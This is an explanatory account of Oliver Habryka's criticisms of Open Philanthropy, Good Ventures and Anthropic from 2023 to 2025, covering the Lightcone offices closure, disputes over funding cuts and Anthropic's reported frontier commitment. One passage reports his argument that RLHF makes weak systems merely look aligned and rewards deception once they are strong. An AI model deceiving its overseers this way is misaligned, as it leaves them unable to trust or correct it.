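# Oliver Habryka's turn against Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, 2023–2025

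## Habryka's early work with Open Philanthropy, and the doubts of 2022 and 2023

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that operates the web forum LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven. The rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around LessWrong, cares about clear reasoning and worries about the risks of advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has provided much of the money in both. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has roots in the same circles. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with the stated aim of developing AI safely.

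Habryka spent most of a decade building shared infrastructure for the effective altruism and AI safety communities, much of it with Open Philanthropy's money. Between 2023 and 2025 he came to say publicly that Open Philanthropy's grants did net harm and that Anthropic had broken its word. He had already written down most of his doubts in October 2022 and January 2023, at first for colleagues.

### LessWrong, the Long-Term Future Fund and the 2022 grants

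Habryka described the revival of LessWrong to the interviewer Daniel Filan in February 2023, in the *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript*. The forum was in decline by about 2016. Its founder, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had stopped leading it, and the moderators had no tools to stop a hostile user who was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked. Habryka, who had just quit a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), got permission to take over the site, learned to program well enough to rebuild it, and promised the main contributors that he would keep it healthy for five years. He thought reliability mattered most because writers had told him they held back for fear the site would decline.

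In the same interview he complained about institutions, including hospitals and newspapers, whose members put protecting reputations ahead of telling the truth. He later made much the same complaint about his funders.

In 2018 CEA handed its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants on long-term risks from donors' contributions, to a new team. Matt Fallshaw chaired it, and Habryka was one of four other members. The staff list of EA Funds, the programme that houses the fund, gives his title as "Fund Manager", and in December 2020 the fund described its managers as volunteers. Matt Wage was chair by June 2020, and Asya Bergal took over in February 2021, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Habryka remained a manager until the team wound the fund up in August 2026, a decision one of its members explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending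 Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

In that time the fund grew from 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Staff at EA Funds acknowledged in 2023 that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy had shared personnel, including Bergal, and that Open Philanthropy had supported the funds. They then set about separating the two organisations. So for some years Habryka judged grant applications alongside people who worked for one of Lightcone's main backers.

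Late in the friendly period, Open Philanthropy recommended its two largest grants to Lightcone, together worth $4.5 million over two years. They were for general support, and Open Philanthropy gave the Lightcone offices and LessWrong as examples of the work. The stated purpose was to grow the community of people working on global catastrophic risks. The grants date from September 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023). Within weeks, Habryka was listing reasons to think that growing that community did harm.

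### The Lightcone Offices, August 2021 to March 2023

The Lightcone offices were a free workspace in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Habryka gave their costs in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), which he wrote with Ben Pace, a colleague who helped run the space. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000. Including some $75,000 a year of staff time, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year. Habryka estimated that the rent was 50% higher than necessary, because Lightcone had started in a WeWork to find out whether anyone wanted an office and then put off signing a long lease. In all, 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and partygoers, and more than a hundred had something like permanent access. Three organisations had their main office there.

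Pace announced the closure on the offices' internal chat in late January 2023, and the offices shut on 24 March. Lightcone had planned to move them into the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had bought and was renovating, but Habryka decided to close them outright instead. He explained that his case for the offices had assumed the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, in which case helping it grow was about the best thing he could do. He was no longer confident of that. He said the chance that the community was harmful was high enough that he could not justify growing it "pretty indiscriminately".

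Some of the reasons for the closure were more mundane. Pace disliked splitting the team between two sites and found an office hard to experiment with, since the hosts mostly commit to providing desks and then not interfering. Few new collaborations had started there. The closure may also have had less effect than it seemed to. One commenter understood that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone.

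### The reasons Habryka gave

The obvious cause for doubt was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a celebrated EA donor, which collapsed in November 2022 amid fraud. Lightcone had taken money from FTX's charitable fund that year. In January 2023 Habryka said the affair was unusual in scale but not very unusual in its causes. He saw the same loose relationship to honesty across the wider community, and the same aggressive plans based on crude reasoning about consequences, though he added that he was unsure of the details.

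The charge was broad, but Habryka's evidence for it was mostly personal observation. His most concrete example was that influential people had privately asked him to delete or punish posts on his own forum arguing that OpenAI did not take AI safety very seriously, that gene drives against malaria were a good idea, and that someone should work on enhancing human intelligence. None of them had first posted an argument against those views. In the discussion on the EA Forum, Habryka also wrote that the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, had repeatedly traded the community's health and honesty for prestige. A commenter who seemed to know MacAskill better replied that MacAskill took on public roles from a sense of duty and found them unpleasant. Habryka later talked with MacAskill and withdrew several specific claims, but kept most of his overall judgement.

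His longest-standing technical worry was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. People compare or rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the early work on RLHF. In his October 2022 list, Habryka objected that RLHF makes a system look aligned (as if it shares its makers' aims) while it is still weak, so people stop taking the problem seriously; that it rewards deception once the system is strong; and that it leads to products that draw money into AI. He made this last objection a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

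Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, answered objections of this kind in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Nobody disputes that the community helped develop the method, and Christiano's manager on the first project was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He also argued that more ambitious safety methods build on RLHF, and that researchers learn more from watching it fail than from arguing about how it might. In the comments he conceded that the better argument for harm is that safety-minded people helped train language models at all, which helps Habryka's case more than it hurts it.

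Habryka had a related, wider complaint that much alignment research was "very suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research", the work of making AI more powerful. He suspected the reason was political. Researchers who can present one project as both kinds of work earn credit with two audiences, and EA was full of talented people socially close to the AI companies. Christiano would attribute the overlap to the subject itself, and would say that a safety field that refused to work on anything useful would have no practice in building things when it needed to. Neither of them offered a way to tell whether the overlap was unavoidable or just convenient.

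Habryka went further and wrote that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. In the thread under the announcement, one commenter guessed that the fraction was 10 to 20 per cent, and Habryka replied that he would put all of DeepMind's alignment work in that group. Rohin Shah, who did some of that work, agreed that a good part of it, including much of his own, was meant to persuade colleagues that the problem was real, and he defended that as worth doing. But he called the claim about all of it "pretty wild" and listed technical projects. Habryka answered that he had meant people's motives and had formed his view from conversations with Shah. They still disagreed, largely because they counted different people as part of the field.

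### DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the regrets

Habryka's largest charge was that the community had helped to create the companies it feared. He wrote that ideas from AI alignment, EA and the rationalist community had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world where none of them existed, though here too he was uncertain. According to the October list, people who hear that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person in every area) could end the world also hear that it is possible and enormously important, and some of them set out to build it. He also considered the explanation that the community simply attracts clever people open to strange ideas, but thought it somewhat less likely.

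Habryka was particularly doubtful about Anthropic. As he summarised it, the company's plan was to do a lot of capabilities research so that it would have influence when AI became dangerous, and then to be more careful and reasonable than everyone else. He did not think the plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he wrote that he could only marginally tell their moral character apart from that of FTX's leadership. Without that trust, backing Anthropic just added another competitor to an arms race. The comparison was harsh, but Habryka was describing how little he could tell about the leaders' character, a couple of months after many people he knew had been wrong to trust Sam Bankman-Fried. He cited no misconduct by Anthropic, and his specific accusations against the company date from 2024 and later.

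Pace was blunter about Amodei. In Pace's view, Amodei commanded orders of magnitude more money and talent than anyone else in the field but had barely explained his views on alignment. From a distance, those views looked to Pace "disastrously optimistic" about how easy the problem would be and about the need to keep up with the best models.

Habryka thought a lot of his own recent work had been bad for the world. His first example was LessWrong. He feared that by making the site look so respectable, he had narrowed the range of ideas people felt free to discuss there. He also worried that the offices had created a social hierarchy with little connection to anything he valued. Under pressure, he had kept out interesting but socially awkward people, which he said was probably "a terrible mistake".

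In the same list, Habryka wrote that he felt alienated as his surroundings grew more professional, and that people in that position tend to invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways. He also admitted to feeling threatened as the field came to prize advanced skill in machine learning. These admissions are a reason not to treat his sense of general decline as independent evidence for the arguments, though they don't refute the arguments themselves.

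### How much acceleration?

In a January 2023 reply to Christiano about RLHF, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities, by starting a race between Microsoft and Google and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that to RLHF. Christiano found the figure totally unreasonable and asked how Habryka had reached it.

Habryka put total yearly investment in AI, broadly defined, at $200 billion to $500 billion. He supposed that it varies by about half from year to year and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on which products take off. $10 billion is between 8 and 20 per cent of that amount, not an absurd share for the most successful AI product ever. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower total, and said that an increase of 2 to 5 per cent in the broad one was probably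 fine. He also pointed out an error that had made Habryka's case look weaker than it was. The total spread can be smaller than the sum of the individual effects because variances add, so a hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion.

They still had to estimate how much sooner this money would bring powerful AI. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release it would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and would do three to five times the damage per dollar. He also allowed for the possibility of a much larger effect on the race between companies, and his estimate came to 8 to 16 weeks. The two ended fairly close, considering how far apart they had started. Habryka worried less about the lost time than about the number of companies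 now competing, and Microsoft and Google seemed to him less careful than the laboratories already in the lead.

The founding of three laboratories should have had a larger effect than one product, but Habryka gave only an upper bound for it. A commenter recalled him suggesting in conversation that the community had brought AGI forward by more than a decade. Habryka replied that a decade in expectation seemed extreme, and put the chance that people close to the rationalist community had sped things up by that much at about 3 per cent. He reasoned that computing hardware keeps getting cheaper, so within ten years someone would have tried what the laboratories were doing anyway. Another commenter, who was "very angry" about it, guessed five years. The difference between a few months and five years is large enough to change what one should think of the whole movement, and both estimates are no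 more than informed guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

Other objections concerned whether Lightcone's influence was good or bad, rather than how large it was. The commenter Noosphere89 had cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80 per cent to somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent, and concluded that Lightcone's influence had been large and good. Someone pointed out that an easy problem does not by itself make Lightcone's contribution positive. A third commenter argued that if alignment is tractable, each extra researcher the offices helped to train does real good, which can outweigh some acceleration of AI, whereas if alignment is very hard, the researchers achieve little and the acceleration still does harm. One researcher who had used the offices during a summer training programme said they had more than tripled his or her pace of learning. The verdict on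 the offices therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which Habryka and his critics already disagreed about.

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage about the three laboratories in the Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and gave it "a different valence". He accepted that the movements had this influence and congratulated them on it. He argued that interest in funding AI safety can't be separated from AI progress, because without progress no one takes much interest in safety. That explains why the money for both arrived together, but Habryka was complaining about the reverse effect, that worry about AI led people to build it. Cowen agreed with him outright on this, writing that the "Doomsters" were in practice the greatest accelerationists.

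Habryka returned to the question in March 2026, in the comments on Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal, who by then worked on the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training for the field, was urging more people to take up such work. A commenter replied that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of earlier recruitment, the whole effort has probably been strongly negative. Habryka called that plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including the movement's long public record of taking the danger seriously for altruistic reasons and its place among the few sources people turn to when deciding what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration. Another participant agreed, and expected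 that without the movement the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare usefully.

This accounting is right, and it softens what he had written in 2023, but it supports Bergal's programme less than it first appears to. The benefits Habryka listed consist mostly of credibility, and in the same comment he said that the biggest problem with most capacity-building is that it undermines what the successful kind has achieved. When pressed for a rule, he offered a rough one that good programmes put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, while bad ones funnel them towards building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves.

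Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter gave the example of a field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, where a training programme sends 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But the programme also adds 500 people to the side that shortens the time available, and for someone with Habryka's worries, that increase matters more than the ratio.

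### Lighthaven

The Rose Garden Inn became Lighthaven, and in early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone had built a grander version of the offices if the offices might have been harmful. Habryka replied in a comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that Lighthaven mostly charges for what it provides, which makes relations with users "a lot less weird and sycophantic". It mostly hosts events and programmes, many of them for people from neighbouring communities, and has some 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. He felt good about supporting everyone in that group, but would have felt conflicted at best, and probably bad, about supporting everyone who had used the offices.

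Pace added that the team had never stopped believing in physical meeting places, and that in January 2023 Pace had instead wanted something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats. Open Philanthropy did not fund Lightcone's new venture on the old terms. Its 2023 grants to Lightcone went mainly to LessWrong, with a $370,000 "exit grant" for the rest. After his experience with both buildings, Habryka wanted to charge for things whenever possible, even if that meant losing some arrangements that would have done good.

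## The break with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, 2023 to 2025

Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to Lightcone totaled $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was the exit grant for Lightcone's other work. This left LessWrong well funded, but much of Lightcone's other work had no long-term backer. That work included two projects that Habryka had hoped would make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

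### Other funders

The older project, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightspeed Grants, the newer one, was meant to let other donors give in a similar way. Habryka wrote on the EA Forum in 2024 that he had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for Lightspeed's development and running costs. After six months of delays, he wrote, Open Philanthropy's staff told him "out of the blue" that they would fund only LessWrong. He said they had never asked what Lightspeed would cost, and his best guess was that they had never really considered it.

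A commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a system that gave away his own money, since that made him a truly independent donor. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's refusal was "not a crazy decision". He said years of discouragement had done more damage, and that he had mostly learned of this discouragement through chance conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. This is thin evidence of a policy, but another participant also recalled senior people in EA relying on two big funders and discouraging attempts to find more.

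Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka. He regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. He explained that when FTX's charitable money appeared, he had felt the movement was on its way to having several large funders. The apology was partial, because he took some of the blame for the concentration of funding but did not confirm that anyone at Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka.

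Habryka and Moskovitz had both favoured the remedy of an endowment, a single large gift to an independent organisation that would make its own grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this to his team, who told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. He came to agree, and gave an example from San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for him, and his only link was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin. Habryka accepted that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but thought it would still have made funding more diverse. By 2024 he believed it was too late to create one.

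### The June 2024 withdrawal

On 14 June 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was leaving "a handful of sub-causes". These made up less than 5 per cent of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. By default it would enter no new causes in the near term. Good Ventures said that rapid expansion had overstretched its leaders, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to and had time for. It said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

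The announcement did not list the sub-causes. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise and named one new area that Good Ventures would not enter, research on whether digital minds could have moral status. Others had to infer the list, and Habryka's version had five entries: rationality community building, the moral status of digital minds, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, human genetic engineering and reproductive technology, and anything politically right-leaning. He guessed that several other kinds of work had also become nearly impossible to fund, including most public communication about AI and broad research on humanity's long-term future.

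Grantees confirmed part of this in November 2024, in the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The research group Rethink Priorities reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80 to 90 per cent of its funding from Open Philanthropy, so it lost most of its income from a cut that was tiny for the funder.

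Lightcone's case was odder, because AI safety remained one of Good Ventures' priorities and LessWrong is one of the main places where AI safety researchers publish. Habryka said that any substantial involvement in an excluded area disqualified the whole organisation, however good its other work was. He named Lightcone, the youth programmes SPARC and ESPR, and AI safety and rationality groups in the Czech Republic as affected. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the rule to him, with occasional exceptions where the excluded work was a small fraction of the total. He therefore called the policy a blacklist, and on LessWrong he called the announcement "quite misleading".

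Moskovitz nearly agreed with the description. He had first tried to remove individual grants he disliked, but found that his impressions when a grant was made did not predict whether he would regret it. He wrote that "broad strokes" were therefore necessary to get rid of enough of the areas causing trouble, and added that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. Habryka thanked him for the clarification and said he would not call the original announcement lying.

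### Reputation and responsibility

They disagreed much more about the motive. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about anything that might hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that could harm them. Moskovitz at first called the guess basically right, and added that the harm fell on the whole movement. He said that research on digital minds, for instance, might lead people to think that worries about AI concerned conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He withdrew the answer when readers took it to mean that he cared only about public relations. He explained that he had agreed because he took the words about weirdness to cover other kinds of harm as well.

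Moskovitz wrote that his political work, which he called "a stressful side hustle", had left him anxious about retribution. Years of thinking had not convinced him that money was better spent on insects than on chickens, cows or pigs. He wrote that energy, attention and political influence were more limited than capital. He also felt responsible for what his money paid for, and no longer wanted to find that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

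Habryka thought that Moskovitz was imposing much of this burden on himself. He argued that people tolerate billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, so they should tolerate some unexplained grants. He expected Moskovitz to gain more respect by funding whatever he thought was good than by funding only what he could defend in public. The Boudin affair is a fair objection. People treat a grant, unlike a yacht purchase, as an endorsement, and they can take a grant to a group with many projects as an endorsement of all of them.

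Moskovitz also objected to how rationalists handle offensive opinions. They practise what they call "decoupling", judging a person's claim on one subject without regard to their views on others. He thought this had become a kind of "purity test" that welcomed people with the most fringe opinions as long as they had one true and contrarian idea. He saw rationalists as the ones who actively made room for such views, even at events run by others, and wrote that he could at least control whether he fuelled this. Commenters took him to mean Manifest, a forecasting conference at Lighthaven that had invited controversial speakers.

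Habryka replied that rationalists are extremely selective about whom they come to respect. On his account, decoupling lets someone into the discussion without making them an authority. He had found many people on LessWrong "despicable", but saw his job as enabling others to form their own opinions of them. He thought that any forum or institution that works will end up hosting people its creators dislike, and that a funder who refuses to support such places is also responsible for what happens without them.

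Habryka and Moskovitz had a moral disagreement about what a funder is responsible for, and describing it as a conflict between courage and concern for reputation leaves most of it out. In 2025 a commenter on the EA Forum, who admitted to knowing little of the background, argued that Habryka habitually described it that way. The commenter believed that Moskovitz objected to racism in the rationalist community because it was wrong, and that Habryka had recast the objection as a worry about appearances. Moskovitz's own comments fit a mixture of motives better than either account. He eventually wrote that he did not want to be "responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

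Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about how the withdrawal would affect other donors. Habryka credited strange, neglected research with attracting Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders and partly blamed its expansion into the same odd areas. McCaleb's Navigation Fund later stepped in to support work on shrimp, insects and wild animals through 2026. This fits Habryka's view of what attracts such donors, and it is also what Good Ventures had said it hoped would happen.

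Habryka and Moskovitz both wanted more funders. Moskovitz said that he had never wanted a monopoly, that his power came from the lack of other donors, and that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. He also took Habryka's word that his decisions were having a chilling effect on the staff. Habryka doubted that new money could fix this from inside Open Philanthropy, because its staff would still weigh Moskovitz's preferences. He thought some of the staff should leave and set up a separate organisation if a donor with more than about $200 million appeared. Another commenter found this too pessimistic, since many think tanks had started with one funder and later served several. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, later ran funds with several donors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. One was a $125 million fund for reducing lead exposure, a far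 less contentious subject than anything on Habryka's list.

### "Quite bad for the world"

In the same discussion, Habryka said he thought the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", and even more so after the cuts. He was confident that most readers would disagree. One reader asked why he thought the portfolio was harmful and not just worse than it could be, and someone pointed to a long comment Habryka had recently written on LessWrong.

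There he argued that Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting the people who created the field. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and about a dozen others who he believed could no longer get money for the work they considered most important, and concluded that "the original geeks are being thoroughly ousted". The remaining grantees, he said, had worked out for themselves that they should avoid controversy and anyone who might embarrass Moskovitz. Nobody could tell what Open Philanthropy really thought, because it would not explain its limits. He also argued that if AI policy groups expected to lose their funding for working with the political right, billions of dollars would push the issue towards one party.

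Much of the list was guesswork about applications that nobody had made, and Habryka corrected it as he went. Paul Christiano could probably have got a grant but avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, and the researcher Carl Shulman was a counterexample. Another commenter suggested instead that Open Philanthropy had only two grantmakers for technical AI safety and did not fund much of it. Habryka replied that it still spent about $50 million a year on such research, in a field of about $400 million, and was by far the largest funder.

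All of this, if right, shows that good people went without money and that others had reasons to keep quiet. To conclude that the grants did net harm, one must also believe that the work Open Philanthropy did fund was harmful or nearly worthless. Habryka argued for this on the grounds that Open Philanthropy was spending millions on growing EA and AI safety while neglecting the institutions that let a growing movement think clearly and correct its mistakes. He compared it to a manager who hires too many people, ignores how they are trained and is to blame when they ruin the company. The argument extends his reason for closing the Lightcone offices and depends on the same uncertain judgement about whether the community's growth does good. In late 2024 he wrote that the harms done by his own wider circle were probably about as large as its benefits, "with unclear overall sign".

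### The ties to Anthropic

Habryka's long comment was a reply to a LessWrong user who distrusted Open Philanthropy for a different reason, its closeness to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The user also thought friendships between the leaders of the two organisations might matter more than money.

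Habryka agreed, but did not think the conflicts of interest explained the worst problems. He attributed the aversion to right-leaning policy work to Moskovitz's role in Democratic politics. He thought criticising Anthropic was only "slightly risky" for a grantee. In his view, it was fine to mix praise and criticism, but not to tell the company that it was harmful or should stop. He believed Open Philanthropy had been much worse about this in the past. He also did not treat Karnofsky as the main culprit, and said in 2025 that Open Philanthropy would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it.

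Others made the charge about Anthropic more forcefully. One commenter asked for any sign that Open Philanthropy's plan was something other than helping Anthropic win the race. Another cited its grants to the safety group Redwood Research, the training programme MATS, a New York University team under Sam Bowman, and Palisade Research. The first commenter, who worked at MATS, replied that many MATS scholars go on to Anthropic and that Bowman now works there. Both facts are true, but this standard is nearly impossible to meet, because Anthropic hires many safety researchers and almost any grant that trains them will help it.

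Karnofsky had addressed his own conflict of interest when he moved to a role without authority over grants. He asked readers to weigh it for themselves, and pointed out that he had publicly favoured a pause in AI development and that most of what he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of his family's shares. He has also objected to people inferring from his marriage that he must agree with Anthropic on some issue.

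Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, has defended the investors' position. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and thought Moskovitz's was similar. He called criticism of this policy fair, but argued that prominent AI founders can always raise money elsewhere. His example is awkward for anyone who thinks the investment corrupted Open Philanthropy, because he was the main donor behind the funding system that Habryka wanted to expand. Longterm Wiki reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. That reduces the worry about private profit, but the movement's largest funders would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

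After Open Philanthropy changed its name, Habryka connected the two complaints more directly. He said he had predicted something like Moskovitz's withdrawal without knowing Moskovitz's views, mainly from watching Anthropic's position among its allies change. He saw a common cause in "power-seeking strategies", in which people gather influence now, hoping to do good with it later. He thought other organisations did this too, and that some of Open Philanthropy's staff resisted it better than most. The person he was answering thought that the strategy Open Philanthropy had worked out years earlier was separate from Moskovitz's dislike of the rationalists, and that Open Philanthropy had lost so many senior people that it should not count as the same organisation. Habryka's explanation is possible, but a prediction recalled afterwards is weak evidence for it.

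### The 2025 podcast

Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton interviewed Habryka about this in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode released on 28 April 2025. His main claim was that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said its staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a good project's risk of embarrassment had to be *obviously* low, not just low. This is compatible with Berger's 2024 warning that grants likely to use up Good Ventures' limited attention would face a higher bar.

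The hosts said that the episode was one-sided and that nobody involved was happy about it. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own and sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. In the comments on the LessWrong page for *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a listener took Habryka to mean that Open Philanthropy would do fine without Good Ventures' constraints. Habryka replied that he thought Open Philanthropy's effect was bad even leaving Good Ventures aside, though he was much less confident of that. Another commenter said that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the talk of reputation an oversimplification. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had been frustrated by particular misreadings but had confirmed "the broad strokes". Moskovitz had confirmed that a blacklist existed, but he had explicitly rejected reputation as the whole explanation, as the commenter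 then showed with a series of quotations.

In the November 2024 thread, someone reposted Habryka's statement that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, and Zach Robinson, the head of CEA, replied, "This is false." Habryka was annoyed that Robinson gave no evidence. He said that several people at or near Open Philanthropy had told him about its reluctance, and suggested that Robinson could fairly have said there was a strong tendency but no absolute rule. Commenters in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* offered counterexamples: a Norwegian think tank, three grants to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration, and a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's criminal justice centre. None of these shows that Good Ventures would still fund conservative AI policy work in the United States after its funding shift.

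In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser responded on behalf of Open Philanthropy that most guesses about why it had declined to fund something were wrong. He also wrote that it considered AI policy work with conservative audiences urgent and neglected, and regularly recommended such projects to several funders. One reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures as one of those funders.

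### Lightcone's fundraising and the partial reopening

In late 2024 Habryka asked the public for money in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Lightcone had around $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend about $3 million over the next twelve months and about $2 million a year after that. It had bought its Berkeley hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Habryka wrote that Lightcone's past funders still considered it cost-effective, but that for other reasons most of them could no longer fund it or expected to give less.

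In asking for donations, he argued that no other organisation had reduced existential risk from AI more cheaply than his in the previous five years, though he said he was not highly confident of this. As evidence, he cited a four- to fivefold rise in activity on LessWrong since 2017, signs that the leaders of most big AI companies had absorbed ideas from the site, and many testimonials from researchers. He acknowledged that traffic alone does not show a large benefit. It is also doubtful that influence on the AI companies supports his case, since he had said he would feel better about a world without several of them.

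Habryka also kept working on alternatives to a single large funder. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he and Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, discussed how to build a better version of SFF's grant process.

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider some areas it had excluded: digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, since by then it was working more with other donors. But the announcement makes sense only if Good Ventures had been restricting right-of-centre policy work until then, which supports the moderate version of Habryka's claim over Robinson's denial. The announcement did not mention rationality community building,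 the exclusion that had affected Lightcone.

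## Three disputes with Anthropic in 2024

In January 2023 Habryka said only that he could not tell whether Anthropic's leaders deserved trust. In 2024 he accused the company of breaking a commitment not to push the frontier, the level of the most capable existing AI models, and of asking staff to promise in secret never to criticise it. The second accusation turned out to be true, but the first still rests on private conversations and people's interpretations of them. Critics also clashed with Anthropic that year over a California safety bill, though Habryka was not prominent in that dispute.

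### Claude 3 and the frontier

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of three models, and advertised the largest, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". The software developer Simon Willison was impressed, writing in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that no other model had consistently beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 in the year since its release. The advertising angered many people on LessWrong, who believed Anthropic had promised not to do this.

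The supposed promise made sense as a safety policy because a company that releases a better model than anyone else's gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic could avoid this by building the best models for its own safety research and releasing them only after a competitor had released something as good.

Two people described conversations with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moskovitz, an early investor, came away believing that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an EA Forum post about a later model. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern recalled a policy of building models at or beyond the frontier for research, but releasing only second-best ones to the public and waiting for someone else to move first. Claude 2, clearly weaker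 than GPT-4, had seemed to fit that policy. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which had also invested early in Anthropic, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

These accounts are good evidence that Amodei said something reassuring, but they are less independent than they look. Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had, and described the policy as the impression "everyone else seems to have". Moskovitz also remembered a policy that allowed a small lead over competitors, while Gwern remembered one that allowed none.

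Anthropic's public wording was vaguer. In March 2023 it wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated models. In one blog post it said that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress. None of this was a promise about future launches. But Anthropic said that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So it had held a model back at least once, for roughly the reason people remembered.

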